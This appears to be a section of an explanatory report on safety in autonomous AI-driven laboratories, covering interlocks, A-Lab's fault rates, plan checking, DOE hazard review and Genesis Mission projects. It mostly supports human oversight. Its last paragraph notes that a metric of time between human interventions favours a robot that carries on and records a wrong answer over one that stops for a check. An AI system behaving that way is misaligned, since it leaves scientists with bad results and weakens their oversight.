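The usual way to make an automated laboratory safe is to separate people from the hazards. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) lists enclosures, controlled atmospheres and interlocks. An interlock is a device that blocks an action when it would be dangerous, for example by keeping a furnace door shut until the furnace cools. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that even the most capable planning software should be physically unable to override an interlock. Like run-time assurance, an interlock works the same way regardless of how the software chose the experiment.

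Some of A-Lab's published procedures also reduce physical risk. The furnaces cool to 100 °C before an arm removes the samples, ethanol evaporates in a closed system, and only the control computer has access to the internet. People still load the ingredients, clean the sample holders and deal with hardware faults. The average fault rate across the stations was about 3.9 percent over 18 months. If that means 3.9 percent of samples at each of the three stations, and faults are independent, the share of samples that run into at least one is

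1 − 0.961³ ≈ 0.11,

or about two samples a day. People can clear a fault at one station while the rest of the laboratory keeps running, so they are probably most exposed to the robots and furnaces at these times. The rate also leaves out any fault that nobody noticed.

*PREVENT* (2025) notes that the laser and force sensors on mobile laboratory robots do not detect hazards such as a spill, a contaminated glove or a vial on the floor. A robot may also drop a vial, or reach for one that is missing, and carry on. *Chemist Eye* (2025) warns that robots might keep working through a fire unless someone shuts them down. It adds that many people in these laboratories come from engineering or computer science and may know less about chemical safety. Both papers describe what could go wrong, but there seems to be no public register of accidents and near misses in autonomous laboratories, so it is hard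 to tell how often they happen.

Other safeguards check a plan before the robots start, as JPL checked Claude's routes on Mars. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes writing limits in a form a computer can check, such as the volume of each container, the maximum stirring speed and which chemicals must never be mixed. It draws on an earlier framework, *Safe-SDL* (2026). A simulated copy of the laboratory would reject any plan that broke a limit, and scientists could inspect unusual steps. The simulation would miss a dangerous pair of chemicals that nobody had listed.

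A plan can also become unsafe after approval. Suppose software approves a plan at 9:00 to put a tray in an empty furnace at 11:00, but a technician leaves another tray in the furnace at 10:00. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) observes that many risks arise when equipment starts without a check of its current state. The system should therefore confirm that the furnace is empty just before the arm moves, using a sensor and not just its record of where the trays are.

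### Hazard review when software chooses the work

Under Integrated Safety Management, the Department of Energy's safety framework for its laboratories, staff define the work, analyse its hazards, put controls in place, do the work within those controls, and use what they learn to improve the controls. Federal worker-safety rules also require the contractors who run the laboratories to prefer removing a hazard, or engineering it out, over relying on procedures and protective clothing.

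These steps depend on someone being able to describe the work before it begins. If software chooses each experiment based on the last one, reviewers can approve every experiment separately, which would mean 21 approvals a day at A-Lab, or approve a range of experiments in advance. Approving a range is much more practical, but reviewers then have to consider everything the software might choose within it.

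Even a modest range contains a lot of experiments. With 30 permitted ingredients and three in each recipe, there are

30 × 29 × 28/6 = 4,060

combinations, before anyone considers temperatures or amounts. There are only 435 pairs, which specialists could review one by one, but a review of pairs would miss a hazard that needs three ingredients together. The Remote Agent's testers ran into the same problem when they tested settings in pairs.

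A-Lab's rules for choosing targets worked partly as a range of this kind. They excluded mercury and arsenic but allowed lead, which is also toxic and appeared in several targets. Allowing lead may be acceptable with good enclosures and ventilation, but a hazard review should record that decision. Limits on the products are also not enough. Some of A-Lab's recipes used ammonium phosphates, which break down when heated and can release ammonia, an irritating gas that would not appear in the target's formula.

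The framework's last two steps also need some adaptation. To keep the work within its controls, a laboratory needs software that blocks any experiment outside the approved range, as well as interlocks in case that software fails. It also needs a rule on which changes require a new review. Adding an ingredient clearly should require one, but replacing the program that picks recipes should not, as long as the approved range and its enforcement stay the same.

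### The Genesis Mission's laboratories

These questions matter more now that the Department of Energy is building many more autonomous laboratories. It leads the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 with the aim of using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that 20 other agencies had committed more than $5 billion by July.

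One project will put a team of AI agents in charge of proposing and testing hypotheses in A-Lab. Berkeley Lab says the agents could speed up reasoning and discovery 100-fold. If they led to even ten times as many experiments, A-Lab would produce about 60 claims of success a day. On the assumptions above, checking them all would take more than 20 specialists. The agents would also read the conclusions of earlier experiments, so they could base new hypotheses on a misidentified compound.

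Another project will extend an AI assistant for operating particle accelerators to more facilities. Accelerators are a good place to try this in terms of physical safety, because they have long had interlocks that shut off the beam if someone enters a dangerous area, regardless of the control software's commands. The interlocks do not stop a badly adjusted beam from ruining an experiment's data.

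The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has commissioned AMP2, a robotic platform for studying microbes that live without oxygen. PNNL also helps lead OPAL, a network that will link autonomous biology laboratories at four sites. Labcompare's *In 5 Years, Federal Lab Wants AI to Influence Every Experiment* describes ARCADIA, a shared system at PNNL that connects AI agents, robots and data. Argonne National Laboratory is developing robots that learn laboratory tasks, and it plans to choose the type of robot for each task based on the task's difficulty and the precision required (XPR Media's *Argonne Researchers to Develop Learning-Based Robots as Step Toward a Scientific Assistant*). The announcements are mostly about speed and scale. None of these laboratories seems to have published a hazard analysis or an error rate for the new systems, though they may have done such work internally.

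Four projects that the department selected in October 2026 pay more attention to assurance, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026):

| Lead laboratory | Project | Planned work on assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Argonne | MAESTRO | Safety mechanisms, and tests of whether robots improve with use |
| Brookhaven | DART | A verified collection of failures, and simulations designed to provoke them |
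| Oak Ridge | TRACE | Contracts stating what each component can do, and tests that outsiders can repeat |
| SLAC | SPIRE | Trials at X-ray and electron facilities, with decisions on timescales from microseconds to hours |

Brookhaven's DART project, which is unrelated to the two NASA missions of that name, comes closest to addressing the problem that A-Lab exposed. It will test whether an experiment's physical and scientific results meet requirements, as well as whether the robot completed its movements. Oak Ridge's contracts resemble the ones engineers planned for Gateway, and they will be useful only if they include the assumptions an experiment depends on, such as that a container is clean or a balance is calibrated. The projects have only just begun, so there is no evidence yet that these plans work.

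The Department of Energy's *Robotics and Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a call for proposals offering about $30 million, listed interlocks, safety limits and fail-safe behaviour as one of six areas that a proposal could address, but did not make that area compulsory. It also suggested measuring the average time between human interventions. A robot that stops so that a person can check a strange result does worse on this measure than one that carries on and records the wrong answer. Laboratories could correct for this by also counting the errors that people find in a random sample of each robot's results.
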